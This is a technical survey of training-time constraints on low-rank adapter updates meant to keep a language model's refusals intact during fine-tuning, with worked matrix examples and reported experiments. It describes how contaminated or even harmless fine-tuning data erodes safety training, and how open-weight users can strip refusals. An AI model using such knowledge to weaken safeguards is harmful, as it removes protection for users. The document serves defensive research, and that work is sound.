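# Constraining low-rank adapter updates during fine-tuning to preserve a model's safety training

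## Why adapter fine-tuning weakens safety training

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to make it better at one job, such as summarising conversations or solving school mathematics. Most models that people fine-tune have already gone through safety training, in which the developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon. Fine-tuning can undo part of this training when someone slips harmful examples into the data, and sometimes even when every example is harmless. One family of remedies restricts the direction in which the model's weights can change during fine-tuning. These methods mostly work on low-rank adapters, the common fine-tuning method that needs the fewest computing resources.

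### The adapter

A language model consists largely of weight matrices. Take one of them, W, with d rows and k columns: it turns an input vector x of length k into an output vector Wx of length d. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes W and trains two small matrices beside it: B, of size d by r, and A, of size r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The layer then computes Wx + BAx. The product BA has the same shape as W and is the update, ΔW. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so ΔW is zero when training begins and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Once training ends, one can add BA into W and have an ordinary matrix again, with no extra computation when the model runs. (They also multiply BA by a constant, α/r, which sets the size of the update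 and leaves its direction alone.)

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, B and A together have only 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 entries, about 0.4% as many.

The shapes of A and B also limit what an adapter can do. A maps the input to r numbers, and B uses them as weights to combine its r columns. So at rank 8 the update responds to at most eight directions of the input and writes in at most eight directions of the output. Training picks whichever directions reduce the task loss, and nothing in plain LoRA keeps them away from the directions that refusals depend on. An output-side constraint multiplies ΔW on the left by a suitable matrix to limit what the update can write, and an input-side constraint multiplies it on the right to limit which inputs the update responds to.

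### Aligned model, base model and the difference between them

A developer first pretrains a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is the base model. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests, either from written demonstrations or from people's preferences between answers. The model that comes out, usually released with "chat" or "instruct" in its name, is the aligned model. (The literature is careless with these words, and several papers write "base model" for the aligned model from which their fine-tuning starts.)

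Many developers of open-weight models publish both versions. Meta released Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, and since the two have the same architecture, anyone can subtract one from the other matrix by matrix:

V = W(aligned) − W(base)

Computing this alignment difference only requires downloading two models and subtracting one's weights from the other's. It needs no safety data or training, which is why Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) built *Safe LoRA* on it.

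However, V includes every change between the two releases, not just those related to safety, such as the change from a text predictor into a conversational assistant. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they assume rather than prove that V identifies a safety-related direction. They also tested a second version of V, replacing the base model with a chat model whose safeguards they had removed by training it on harmful samples. Their method performed almost the same with either version. The base model is therefore a workable substitute for the chat model without safeguards, but the result doesn't show how much of V concerns refusals. Li, Si and colleagues (2025) also point out in *SaLoRA* that a user who cannot get the base version of a chat model has no V to use.

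### How much safety is lost

Three quantities recur in the experiments. The harmful score is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers unsafely, as labelled by a judge model. Many papers call this the attack success rate. Some papers instead report a judge's average grade from 1 (safest) to 5. Utility is the model's performance on the task it was fine-tuned for, such as accuracy on mathematics problems or overlap with reference summaries. The contamination ratio, p, is the share of fine-tuning examples that are harmful.

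Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each attention layer. GPT-4 then graded the harmfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 5 on a benchmark covering 11 categories of harmful request. The original model scored 1.058. After training on only 100 harmful examples, it scored 4.66. After training on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset of about 50,000 records with no harmful content, it scored 2.25.

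A cruder measure from the same experiments, the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase, rose from 3% to 96% in the harmful case and to 87% in the Alpaca case, though the grade of 2.25 suggests that many of the non-refusals in the Alpaca case were fairly mild.

Their most realistic case lies in between. They mixed 100 harmful examples into 1,000 dialogue summaries (p is about 0.09), and the grade was 2.63, compared with 1.27 for the summaries alone. The overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-1 F1) rose from 34% before fine-tuning to 49.6% with clean data and 50.7% with contaminated data, so a developer who looked only at task performance would have slightly preferred the contaminated model.

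These measurements were made in 2024 on a 2023 model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the same harmful set on newer, smaller models, with Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge and 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench. Because the judges and prompts differ, the scores below are reliably comparable only within a row.

| Aligned model, LoRA fine-tuning | Before | Harmful examples only | Harmless data |
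|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (Hsu and colleagues) | 1.058 | 4.66 | 2.25 (full Alpaca) |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Springer and colleagues) | 1.24 | 4.55 | 2.68 (100 Alpaca examples), 3.63 (100 mathematics problems) |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Springer and colleagues) | 1.11 | 4.89 | 1.31 (100 Alpaca examples), 1.10 (100 mathematics problems) |

The results in the harmful column have hardly changed in two years. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on only 10 harmful examples left Gemma-2-2B with attack success above 70% on three benchmarks.

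The results in the harmless column vary much more. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but the harmfulness score of Llama-3.2-3B with an adapter barely changed on the harmless sets, and on the mathematics problems it was slightly below the starting value. Hsu and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost very little safety when fine-tuned on Alpaca at any learning rate a normal user would choose.

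The amount of fine-tuning data seems to matter a lot. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca and measured attack success on a benchmark of harmful requests. With LoRA, the success rate went from 6.2% before training to 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. Full fine-tuning raised it to 75.4% after only 100 examples. At least in this setup, an adapter delays the damage, so a short trial run can miss it. The same LoRA recipe with 5,000 examples moved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 7.3% to 9.1%. Llama was more fragile than Qwen here but less fragile in the table above, so a model's family is a poor guide to its risk.

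Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, are more sceptical that training on harmless data weakens safety. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on harmless datasets for five epochs (passes through the data). On the tasks with checkable answers, safety generally got worse in the first two epochs and then recovered. By the end, Llama-3.1-8B was about as safe as at the start, and Qwen3-4B, which started with a harmful score of 27%, had mostly improved. Qwen3-4B's worst score, 49%, came after training on multiple-choice science questions. But by then the model was answering safety prompts with single letters, and the judge model labelled many of those letters unsafe.

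The evidence that fine-tuning on contaminated data weakens safety training is among the strongest in this field. Harmless data can also do serious damage, but the results depend on the model, the dataset, the length of the run and the judge used to score responses.

### Why harmless data can do it

The simplest explanation is that the training objective has no term for preserving refusals. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says the objective "rewards task compliance rather than safety preservation". *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the developer's goal as minimizing task loss while keeping the model's answers to harmful prompts within a small distance ε of its original answers. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes task loss without that constraint.

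Fine-tuning often damages safety training, even though safety appears to depend on a small part of a model's billions of parameters. Springer and colleagues calculate that if refusals depend on d directions out of n, a random update has only about d/n of its squared length in those directions, which is close to zero. If updates were random, fine-tuning for an unrelated task should therefore be harmless. They argue that the first steps of training may well avoid the sensitive directions, but that the curvature of the task's loss then bends the path towards them. Under their assumptions, the damage to safety early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so it would look sudden.

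There is little evidence that the theory holds for adapters. Springer and colleagues built a score for how much an update overlaps with the sensitive directions. The score mostly separated dangerous datasets from safe ones in full fine-tuning, but with LoRA it had no clear relation to whether a dataset was dangerous.

Guo and colleagues found that after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the model's internal signal for refusal was still present, but the signal for compliance exceeded it near the output. Copying the final layer's activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusing. Ten safety examples were enough to return attack success to zero. On this account, the model still represents a request as harmful, but that representation no longer leads to refusal. They also tested a popular rival explanation, that a few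 unusual examples conflict with safety and cause most of the harm. Choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least lowered attack success from 76% to 53%, which is still far from safe.

Li and colleagues found that LoRA changes the model's internal features on harmful prompts enough that a classifier trained on the original features makes errors. These findings don't establish which directions matter, but they do give a reason to try a constraint. If refusals depend on a few directions, protecting them might reduce task performance only slightly.

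### Projection

A subspace is the set of all mixtures of a few chosen directions. Make those directions perpendicular to one another and of length one, and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix U. Then P = UUᵀ is a projector. Multiplying a vector by P keeps the part that lies inside the subspace and discards the rest, and doing it a second time changes nothing, so PP = P. The matrix I − P, where I is the identity, keeps exactly what P discards. Any update therefore splits into two parts:

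ΔW = PΔW + (I − P)ΔW

In two dimensions, with the horizontal axis as the subspace, the vector (3, 4) splits into (3, 0) and (0, 4).

These methods suppress one of the two parts, either completely, by projecting, or gradually, by adding a penalty to the loss. Researchers disagree about which part to suppress. Safe LoRA and SaLoRA both aim to preserve refusals, but they make opposite choices. Safe LoRA builds its subspace from V, keeps PΔW and suppresses (I − P)ΔW. SaLoRA builds its subspace from the model's own features on harmful prompts, keeps (I − P)ΔW and suppresses PΔW.

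Springer and colleagues argue that such projections give only temporary protection, because the curvature of the loss steers training back into the sensitive directions. That seems too strong for a projector built into the adapter. If the layer always computes (I − P)BAx, the update has no component in the chosen subspace at any step, whatever the curvature. Their concern still applies if the sensitive directions shift as the weights change, or if the method estimated them badly at the start.

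### Who can impose a constraint, and when

A constraint on the update works only if whoever runs the training includes it. A fine-tuning service can enforce one because customers only send data and the provider runs the code. Careful developers can also use one when they fine-tune their own models. These methods therefore protect against accidents and against bad data sent to a service. They don't protect against someone who has downloaded open weights and wants to remove the refusals, because that person will run plain LoRA instead. They do cover a gap that data screening leaves, since harmless examples that damage safety contain nothing for a toxicity filter to catch, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes.

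Other defences act before or after fine-tuning. Some change the safety training itself so that the released weights are harder to corrupt. Only these could work against someone who downloads the model and fine-tunes it themselves, because the protection is in the weights, although *Antibody* (2026) cautions that it may not hold against long training runs or large learning rates. Others repair the model after fine-tuning, as Safe LoRA does with a single projection of the finished adapter. Unlike these repairs, training-time constraints require access to the training run, but they let the optimiser search for a way to learn the task within the directions the constraint allows.

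## Choosing which part of the update to suppress

Ideally, a constraint would act directly on the model's answers to harmful prompts, as Zhang and colleagues propose. Nobody can impose that on a single weight matrix, because the answers depend on all the matrices at once. Training-time methods therefore impose a simpler condition on each update ΔW, and there are four main candidates:

- Keep ΔW inside the column space of V, which is the set of outputs that the alignment difference can produce, and suppress the rest.
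- Keep ΔW orthogonal (perpendicular) to V's main directions, the ones in which V writes most strongly, and suppress the part along them.
- Keep whatever ΔW adds to the layer's output orthogonal to the layer's safety features, meaning its outputs on harmful prompts with safe answers, and suppress the part along those features.
- Make ΔW give zero on the inputs that harmful prompts produce at that layer, and suppress the part that responds to them.

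### One update under each constraint

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and fine-tuning has produced this update:

ΔW = [[3, 1], [4, 2]]

Suppose also that the output direction (1, 0) carries safety and that harmful prompts give the layer the input (1, 0). The projector onto the safety direction is P = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. Multiplying ΔW on the left by P keeps the top row, giving [[3, 1], [0, 0]], whose squared norm (the sum of its squared entries) is 10. Multiplying on the left by I − P keeps the bottom row, giving [[0, 0], [4, 2]], whose squared norm is 20. In this example, keeping the update inside V therefore discards two thirds of its squared norm, while keeping it out of V discards one third.

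Multiplying by I − P on the right removes the first column instead of the first row and leaves [[0, 1], [0, 2]].

| Part of the update that remains | Update | Added output on the harmful input (1, 0) | Added output on another input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (plain LoRA) | [[3, 1], [4, 2]] | (3, 4) | (1, 2) |
| Inside V's column space | [[3, 1], [0, 0]] | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Orthogonal to V's main directions | [[0, 0], [4, 2]] | (0, 4) | (0, 2) |
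| Orthogonal to safety features | [[0, 0], [4, 2]] | (0, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Zero on harmful inputs | [[0, 1], [0, 2]] | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |

The middle two constraints give the same result only because the example uses (1, 0) for both V and the safety features. In a real model the two are separate estimates and could point in quite different directions, so an update could lie in V's column space and still be orthogonal to the safety features.

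An output-side constraint applies to every input, including harmless ones, so it also changes the output on (0, 1). An input-side constraint leaves that output unchanged and makes the output on the harmful input exactly zero. Both are easy to combine with LoRA and keep the adapter the same size. Since P(BA) = (PB)A, a left projection only changes B, and since (BA)P = B(AP), a right projection only changes A.

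### Inside V or out of it

Keeping the update inside V makes sense if moving the weights further in the direction safety training moved them is harmless, while moving them in other directions may damage safety. Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that departures from V are the root cause of the safety loss in LoRA fine-tuning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a training penalty on the same idea in *AsFT*. They moved the weights of Llama-2-7B along V and along a direction learned from harmful data, and recorded how far they could go in each case before safety broke down. The limit was 0.1287 along V and 0.0099 along the harmful direction, so the model tolerated about 13 times as much movement along V.

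This is good evidence against moving in the harmful direction, but much weaker evidence for suppressing everything outside V. Earlier work that Yang and colleagues start from found that moderate random perturbations also left safety intact. A random direction overlaps very little with V, so much of the space outside V appears to be safe too.

The update ΔW = −V is also a simple counterexample. Adding it to the aligned weights gives back the base weights, which undoes the safety training completely. Yet every column of −V lies in V's column space, so projecting onto that space leaves the update unchanged. A rank-8 adapter can't reproduce −V exactly, but it can reverse V along its eight strongest directions. The constraint is only safe if fine-tuning doesn't tend to reverse V in this way.

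Keeping the update orthogonal to V's main directions blocks this reversal. This assumes that safety training encoded the refusals in those directions, so later training should not change them. New tasks must also not need updates in those directions, or the constraint will hurt performance on them.

Whether they are seems to depend on how the developer did the safety training. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares the leading directions of a safety update with those of the model's weights, where a similarity of zero means fully orthogonal. Safety training with LoRA typically gave a similarity below 0.1, while full fine-tuning generally gave more than 0.4. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes the same pattern for both the directions an update reads from and those it writes into. Developers usually make released chat models with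 full fine-tuning, and V also contains their instruction training, so V's main directions probably overlap with ones the model uses for ordinary work. Neither paper measures the overlap with a later task's update, which determines how much suppressing those directions would reduce performance on that task.

*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) comes close to this option but doesn't use V. It splits the update into an "alignment-sensitive" part PΔW and a "task-specific" part (I − P)ΔW. It finds the sensitive directions from the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of the loss gradient multiplied by its own transpose. A small change in the weights along a direction with a large eigenvalue in this matrix has a large effect on the loss. Such a direction isn't necessarily relevant to safety, so the method also projects synthetic adapter updates onto each direction and measures how much the refusals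 change. The most direct test of keeping updates out of V is an ablation by Yang and colleagues, in which penalising the part along V left harmful scores high at every penalty strength.

These opposites are easy to confuse because papers use the same terms for different things. *AsFT* uses "orthogonal" for the part of the update that its penalty suppresses, while *SaLoRA* uses it for the part that it keeps. "Safety subspace" normally means the directions that carry safety behaviour, but *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the directions in which updates remain free. Anyone implementing one of these methods should go by the formula and check whether the matrix that multiplies ΔW came from the large singular values or the small ones.

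"Orthogonal to V" also has two mathematical meanings. It can mean that V and ΔW are orthogonal when each is treated as one long vector, so the products of their matching entries sum to zero. It can also mean that every column of ΔW is orthogonal to every column of V, which is far stricter. Let V = [[1, −3], [0, 0]], whose column space is the direction (1, 0). The ΔW above meets the first condition, since the products sum to 3 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = 0 and the cosine similarity is therefore zero, but a third of the update's squared length still lies in V's column space.

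One of Yang and colleagues' main arguments is that harmful updates lie mainly in the space orthogonal to V. Their evidence is an average cosine similarity of only 0.00063 between V and updates trained on harmful data. But the cosine treats each set of weights as a single direction, whereas their penalty uses column spaces, so a cosine near zero doesn't show how much of a harmful update the penalty would apply to.

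### Protecting outputs or inputs

The other two options estimate the protected directions from the model's activity on harmful prompts. Li and colleagues pass about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the model and collect each layer's outputs, WX, where X holds the layer's inputs. They take the leading singular directions of WX as the columns of U and multiply the adapter's output by I − UUᵀ.

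They want to minimise the overlap between what the adapter adds on harmful prompts and what the layer already produces there, but the overlap depends on an adapter that hasn't been trained yet. So they minimise the size of (I − UUᵀ)WX, which bounds the overlap for an adapter of a given size. Setting I − UUᵀ to zero would minimise this but make the adapter useless, so they limit U to a small number of columns, which they call the safety rank.

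When the safety rank is small, this constraint removes little of the update. If U has 32 columns and the layer has 4096 outputs, a random update loses on average 32/4096 of its squared length, or 0.8%. Keeping a random update inside a 32-dimensional subspace of V would remove 99.2%. These figures are only a guide because real updates aren't random, but removing a small subspace clearly leaves much more room to learn the task than keeping only a small subspace.

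This assumes that refusals depend only on the part of the output along the safety features. That may not hold exactly, because models such as Llama rescale vectors to a standard length between layers. Suppose the vector entering that step on a harmful prompt was (5, 0), where the first coordinate is the safety component, and the constrained update adds (0, 4). The safety component is still 5, but the vector's length grows from 5 to 6.4, so after rescaling to length one, the safety component is 0.78 instead of 1.

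An input-side constraint avoids this problem by leaving the layer's output on the sampled harmful inputs unchanged. Peng and colleagues collect the inputs X that reach a layer when the aligned model correctly refuses harmful prompts, and require ΔWX = 0, so that (W + ΔW)X = WX. To find directions in which these inputs have almost no component, they take the eigenvectors of XXᵀ whose eigenvalues fall below a small threshold, and build a projector Π onto them. Replacing ΔW with ΔWΠ makes the update's output on those inputs approximately zero. The threshold is necessary because, with enough varied prompts, the inputs have at least a small component in every direction, and then only a zero update satisfies ΔWX = 0 exactly.

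Peng and colleagues argue that constraining the weights still isn't enough. If we ignore the activation function, the change in a layer's output is approximately WΔh + ΔWh, where h is the original input and Δh is the change in it. The projector removes the ΔWh term, but the WΔh term remains because the frozen weights still pass on any change in the input. They therefore also penalize changes in the model's internal features.

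However, Δh would stay zero if the update to every trained matrix gave exactly zero on that matrix's original harmful inputs, because each matrix would then pass unchanged values to the next. The argument therefore applies when training also changes unconstrained matrices, when the projector is only approximate, or when a new harmful prompt differs from the sampled ones. All three are likely in practice, so an input-side constraint is exact for one layer in theory but only approximate for a whole model.

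Another weakness is that both Li and colleagues and Peng and colleagues build their projectors from harmful prompts only, without subtracting what those prompts share with ordinary text. The leading directions may therefore partly encode grammar or conversation format, and protecting them could block useful learning without helping to preserve refusals. Peng and colleagues also cite work suggesting that safety features aren't linearly distinct from other features. If so, no choice of U would separate them cleanly.

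An input-side constraint can also freeze parameters instead of projecting the update. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) expresses the adapter's A matrix in coordinates based on safety inputs and freezes the entries of A and B that matter most for safety. A standard adapter starts with ΔW = 0, so it contains no aligned weights to protect. The method therefore initializes the adapter with the leading singular components of the aligned weights and leaves the remainder in the frozen matrix, which keeps the model's initial behaviour the same. But each entry of BA is a sum of r products, so freezing some entries of A and B doesn't fix any particular entry of BA. This makes the LoRA version looser than the full-weight version, which fixes individual coefficients exactly.

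In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few side-by-side tests of methods with different signs. They mixed 1,000 unsafe examples (5% of the total) with 19,000 harmless ones and counted how many answers to a set of harmful prompts contained no refusal phrase.

| Method | What it keeps | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | Everything | 60.58% | 48.85% |
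| Safe LoRA | The part inside V, in selected layers | 62.12% | 4.04% |
| SaLoRA | The part orthogonal to safety features | 40.58% | 54.62% |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | Mainly the part outside high-curvature directions | 71.54% | 49.23% |

Safe LoRA worked very well on Gemma and failed on Llama. SaLoRA helped somewhat on Llama and not at all on Gemma. The test doesn't cleanly compare the signs, because it used one random seed and mostly default settings, and Safe LoRA acted only after training. Still, the results give little support for the idea that one sign is right for every model.

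### When the exact projector suppresses nothing

The textbook projector onto the column space of V is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Hsu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both use this formula to define their methods. But if V is square and invertible, then (VᵀV)⁻¹ = V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹, and the formula collapses:

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = VV⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ = I

For example, let V = diag(2, 1), the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Then VᵀV = diag(4, 1), its inverse is diag(0.25, 1), and the projector is diag(2 × 0.25 × 2, 1 × 1 × 1) = diag(1, 1). The columns of an invertible matrix span the whole output space, so every possible update lies in their span.

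If V is the whole space, a method that keeps the update inside V suppresses nothing, and Yang and colleagues' penalty would be zero for any adapter. A method that instead removes the part of the update inside V would delete all of it, because I − P is zero, and the model couldn't learn.

This is likely to matter in practice. A square matrix fails to be invertible only if some of its columns are exact linear combinations of the others, which would be surprising after a long run of full fine-tuning. If V has more rows than columns, its columns can't span the output space, so the formula gives a projector other than the identity. If V has more columns than rows, VᵀV has no inverse. Using a pseudo-inverse instead, which exists for every matrix, usually gives the identity again.

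Hsu and colleagues' results don't match this algebra. When they applied the exact formula to a model trained on purely harmful examples, its harmfulness grade fell from 4.66 to 1.18 on the 1 to 5 scale. Multiplying by the identity would have left the grade at 4.66, so the matrix they computed was not the identity.

The shape of V can't be the reason, because the adapters were on the query and value matrices, which are square in this model. V might have been exactly rank-deficient, but numerical error seems more likely. Computing VᵀV squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of V (the strengths with which V acts along its different directions). If that ratio is 10,000 for V, it is 100 million for VᵀV, and an inverse computed in single precision, which carries roughly seven digits, can be badly wrong. A pseudo-inverse routine that treats small singular values as zero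 would also explain the result, since it would truncate V without anyone having chosen to. The main text of the *Safe LoRA* paper doesn't give the rank of V, the precision or the inversion routine, so the cause is uncertain.

Anyone who computes such a matrix can test it in two ways. PP should equal P up to rounding error, and the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) should equal the number of directions P keeps. A 4096 by 4096 projector with a trace of 4096 keeps every direction.

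### Truncation and Safe LoRA's shortcut

One way to get a true projector is to keep only V's top k singular directions. If U_k has those directions as columns, P = U_kU_kᵀ projects onto exactly those k directions. For V = diag(2, 1) and k = 1, P = diag(1, 0), which keeps the top row of the example update and sets the other row to zero.

Choosing k is difficult. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues keep enough directions to account for 95% of V's energy, the sum of its squared singular values. For diag(2, 1), the squared singular values are 4 and 1, so the top direction has only 80% of the energy. The 95% rule would keep both directions and return the identity. Truncation therefore helps only if V's energy is concentrated in relatively few directions, and its results are hard to interpret without knowing k for each matrix.

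Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also truncate on both sides, with one projector for V's output directions and another for its input directions. This splits ΔW into four blocks. If both projectors are diag(1, 0), each block of the example is a single entry. The 3 lies inside both subspaces, the 1 and the 4 each lie inside one, and the 2 lies outside both.

Their method is applied after training. It keeps the 3, which is the fully aligned block, and divides each of the other blocks by 1 + E/E_ref, where E is the block's squared norm and E_ref is the squared norm of the fully aligned block plus 5% of the total squared norm. Here E_ref = 9 + 0.05 × 30 = 10.5, and the update becomes approximately [[3, 0.91], [1.58, 1.45]]. The 4 shrinks the most because it was the largest block in the original update.

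Hsu and colleagues instead replace the exact formula with VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. They introduced this shortcut for speed, as it took 0.0086 seconds to compute, compared with 2.17 seconds for the exact version. Speed is a weak reason, since the calculation is done only once. Even if each of the 64 query and value matrices in Llama-2-7B took 2.17 seconds, the total would be under two and a half minutes. The shortcut scored better on the purely harmful data, with a harmfulness grade of 1.055 against 1.18 and a general ability score of 6.34 against 5.96 out of 10. After training on Alpaca, the two versions were nearly equal.

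The shortcut is not a projector. For V = diag(2, 1), ‖V‖ is √5, and the shortcut gives approximately diag(1.79, 0.45), which amplifies the first output direction by 79% and more than halves the second. Applying it twice gives diag(3.2, 0.2), whereas applying a projector twice gives the same result as applying it once.

The shortcut also depends on the scale of V. Dividing V by ten leaves its column space and singular directions unchanged, but the shortcut becomes diag(0.179, 0.045) and now shrinks everything. The shortcut's trace, which is the sum of its scaling factors, equals ‖V‖. Suppose the entries of a 4096 by 4096 V have a typical size of 0.001. Then ‖V‖ is about 4.1, and the 4096 scaling factors average only 0.001. A few strong directions of V might survive, but for most updates the shortcut would nearly delete the adapter from that layer.

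Hsu and colleagues' results on the harmful data are consistent with this. When they projected every adapted layer, the model scored almost the same as the original on harmfulness (1.055 against 1.058) and general ability (6.34 against 6.31), and 3.03% of both models' answers lacked a refusal phrase. A good constraint would produce such scores when the data contains nothing useful to learn, but removing the adapter would too. On the contaminated summarisation data, they projected only seven layers, and the model kept nearly all of its improvement on the task.

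### What each choice requires

| Constraint | Base checkpoint | Harmful prompts | Setting that determines its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside V's column space | Yes | No | Number of V's directions kept |
| Orthogonal to V's main directions | Yes | No | Number of V's directions removed |
| Orthogonal to safety features | No | Yes, with safe answers | Safety rank |
| Zero on harmful inputs | No | Yes, ones the model refuses | Eigenvalue threshold |

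A developer who uses V doesn't need to collect safety data, but V also brings in everything else it contains. A developer can use harmful prompts even without the base version, but this protects only the kinds of refusals that the prompts cover. If the sample has nothing about fraud, for example, refusals about fraud may not survive.

Harmful data can also be used when the base checkpoint is unavailable. Yang and colleagues tested a variant of their penalty that learns harmful directions from such data and pushes the update to be orthogonal to them, so the penalty now suppresses the estimated directions. Across five training set sizes with p = 0.1, this variant had an average harmful score of 9.0%, compared with 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.2% for the version that uses V.

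Each of the four constraints needs either a base checkpoint or harmful prompts. OPLoRA, which Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe as related to their own method, needs neither, because it keeps updates away from the main singular directions of the frozen weights. It is meant to stop the model from forgetting what it learned in pretraining, and it protects refusals only to the extent that they depend on those directions.

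## Penalising updates that leave the alignment direction

A penalty still lets the optimiser move the weights in a suppressed direction, but doing so raises the loss. The main penalty built on V is AsFT (Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning), which Yang and colleagues designed to suppress the part of each update that lies outside V's column space.

### How AsFT trains an adapter

1. Compute V for every matrix that will receive an adapter.
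2. Build a matrix C from V. Multiplying an update by C on the left should keep the part inside V's column space, and multiplying by M = I − C should keep the part outside.
3. At every training step, compute the task loss and add λ times the squared norm of the outside part. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Update A and B by gradient descent as usual. V and C stay fixed.

The training objective is therefore:

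L = L_task + λ‖MBA‖²

Let G be the gradient of the task loss with respect to ΔW. Since M is symmetric, the two adapter matrices receive these gradients:

∂L/∂B = GAᵀ + 2λM²BAAᵀ

∂L/∂A = BᵀG + 2λBᵀM²BA

The first term in each line is the gradient of plain LoRA, and the second shrinks the part of the update outside V towards zero. If C is a true projector, M² equals M. LoRA starts with B at zero, so the penalty has no effect at the first step. It takes effect once the update has moved outside V, and it gets stronger the further the update goes.

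For the earlier example, ΔW = [[3, 1], [4, 2]], with C = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], the outside part is the bottom row, so the penalty at λ = 1 is 4² + 2² = 20. Its gradient with respect to ΔW is [[0, 0], [8, 4]], so the penalty does not affect the top row.

The penalty shrinks the part of the update outside V but doesn't remove it. Suppose the task loss for one entry x outside V is (h/2)(x − t)², where t is the value that minimises the task loss and h measures how strongly the loss depends on x. Adding λx² moves the minimum from t to t × h/(h + 2λ). With h = 2, half of the change survives at λ = 1 and about 9% at λ = 10. Changes that strongly affect the training loss survive best, which helps the task but also preserves the effect of harmful examples that push consistently in one direction.

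Yang and colleagues use rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 8 and λ = 1. They train for 10 epochs, usually on 1,000 examples with p = 0.1, which makes 1,250 steps.

λ = 1 may not carry over to a reimplementation. The published objective is written for a single ΔW, but Llama-2-7B has 64 query and value matrices, and averaging the penalty over them instead of summing it would make it 64 times weaker. The penalty also depends on whether ΔW includes LoRA's scaling constant α/r, since a constant of 2 would quadruple it. The correction that Marchenko Breneur and colleagues apply after training avoids this problem by setting each penalty from the relative sizes of the parts of the update, so rescaling the whole adapter doesn't change the penalties.

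### What the penalty suppresses in practice

The penalty depends on C, which Yang and colleagues define as the exact projector. With this definition, the penalty vanishes if V is square and invertible, as the previous section showed.

V can be invertible even when its effective rank is low, so the reported effective rank of about 700, compared with a full rank of about 4,000, does not fix the problem with the exact formula. Effective rank here is the sum of the singular values divided by the largest one. A 4096 by 4096 matrix with one singular value of 1 and 4,095 singular values of 0.17 has an effective rank of about 697, and it is still invertible. A low effective rank means that V's singular values are uneven, which does not affect the exact projector.

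Yang and colleagues replace the exact projector with Safe LoRA's shortcut, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, to save computation. The shortcut depends on the scale of V, so the penalty does too. The table gives the penalty on the example update at λ = 1 for several choices of C.

| Matrix used as C | Penalty on [[3, 1], [4, 2]] |
|---|---|
| Exact projector, V = diag(2, 1) | 0 |
| Projector onto V's top direction only | 20 |
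| Shortcut, V = diag(2, 1) | 12.3 |
| Shortcut, V divided by 10 | 25.0 |
| Shortcut, V divided by 1,000 | 29.9 |
| No C at all (penalty on the whole update) | 30 |

As V gets smaller, the shortcut approaches a penalty on the whole update. In the third row, it instead multiplies V's top direction by 1.79, overshooting 1, so M penalises that direction about twice as heavily per unit of squared length as the weaker one.

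Real alignment differences are probably at the small end. In the earlier example of a 4096 by 4096 V with ‖V‖ of about 4.1, the shortcut's scaling factors average 0.001, so an average direction receives about 99.8% of the full penalty. V's strongest direction should be penalised least, but the effective rank limits its singular value. The singular values can sum to at most √4096 × 4.1, or about 262, so with an effective rank of 700 the largest is at most 0.37. Its scaling factor is then at most 0.37²/4.1, or about 0.034, which leaves at least 93% of the full penalty. V's entries would have to be around 0.03 before even the strongest direction could avoid the penalty entirely.

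The 700 is an average over many matrices and the size of V's entries (0.001) is an assumption, so individual matrices could behave differently. Still, on these numbers the penalty is very nearly λ‖BA‖². That is ordinary weight decay towards the aligned model: it discourages any change, in any direction, and V hardly matters. (The weight decay built into the AdamW optimiser is slightly different, since it shrinks A and B separately instead of their product.)

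Anyone running an AsFT implementation can check which case applies by computing ‖Mu‖² and ‖Mz‖², where u is V's strongest output direction and z is a random direction, both scaled to length one. If both values are near zero, the penalty does nothing. If both are near one, it is weight decay. With a projector onto a few main directions of V, the value is zero for u and nearly one for z, as intended.

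### The evidence for a narrow safety basin

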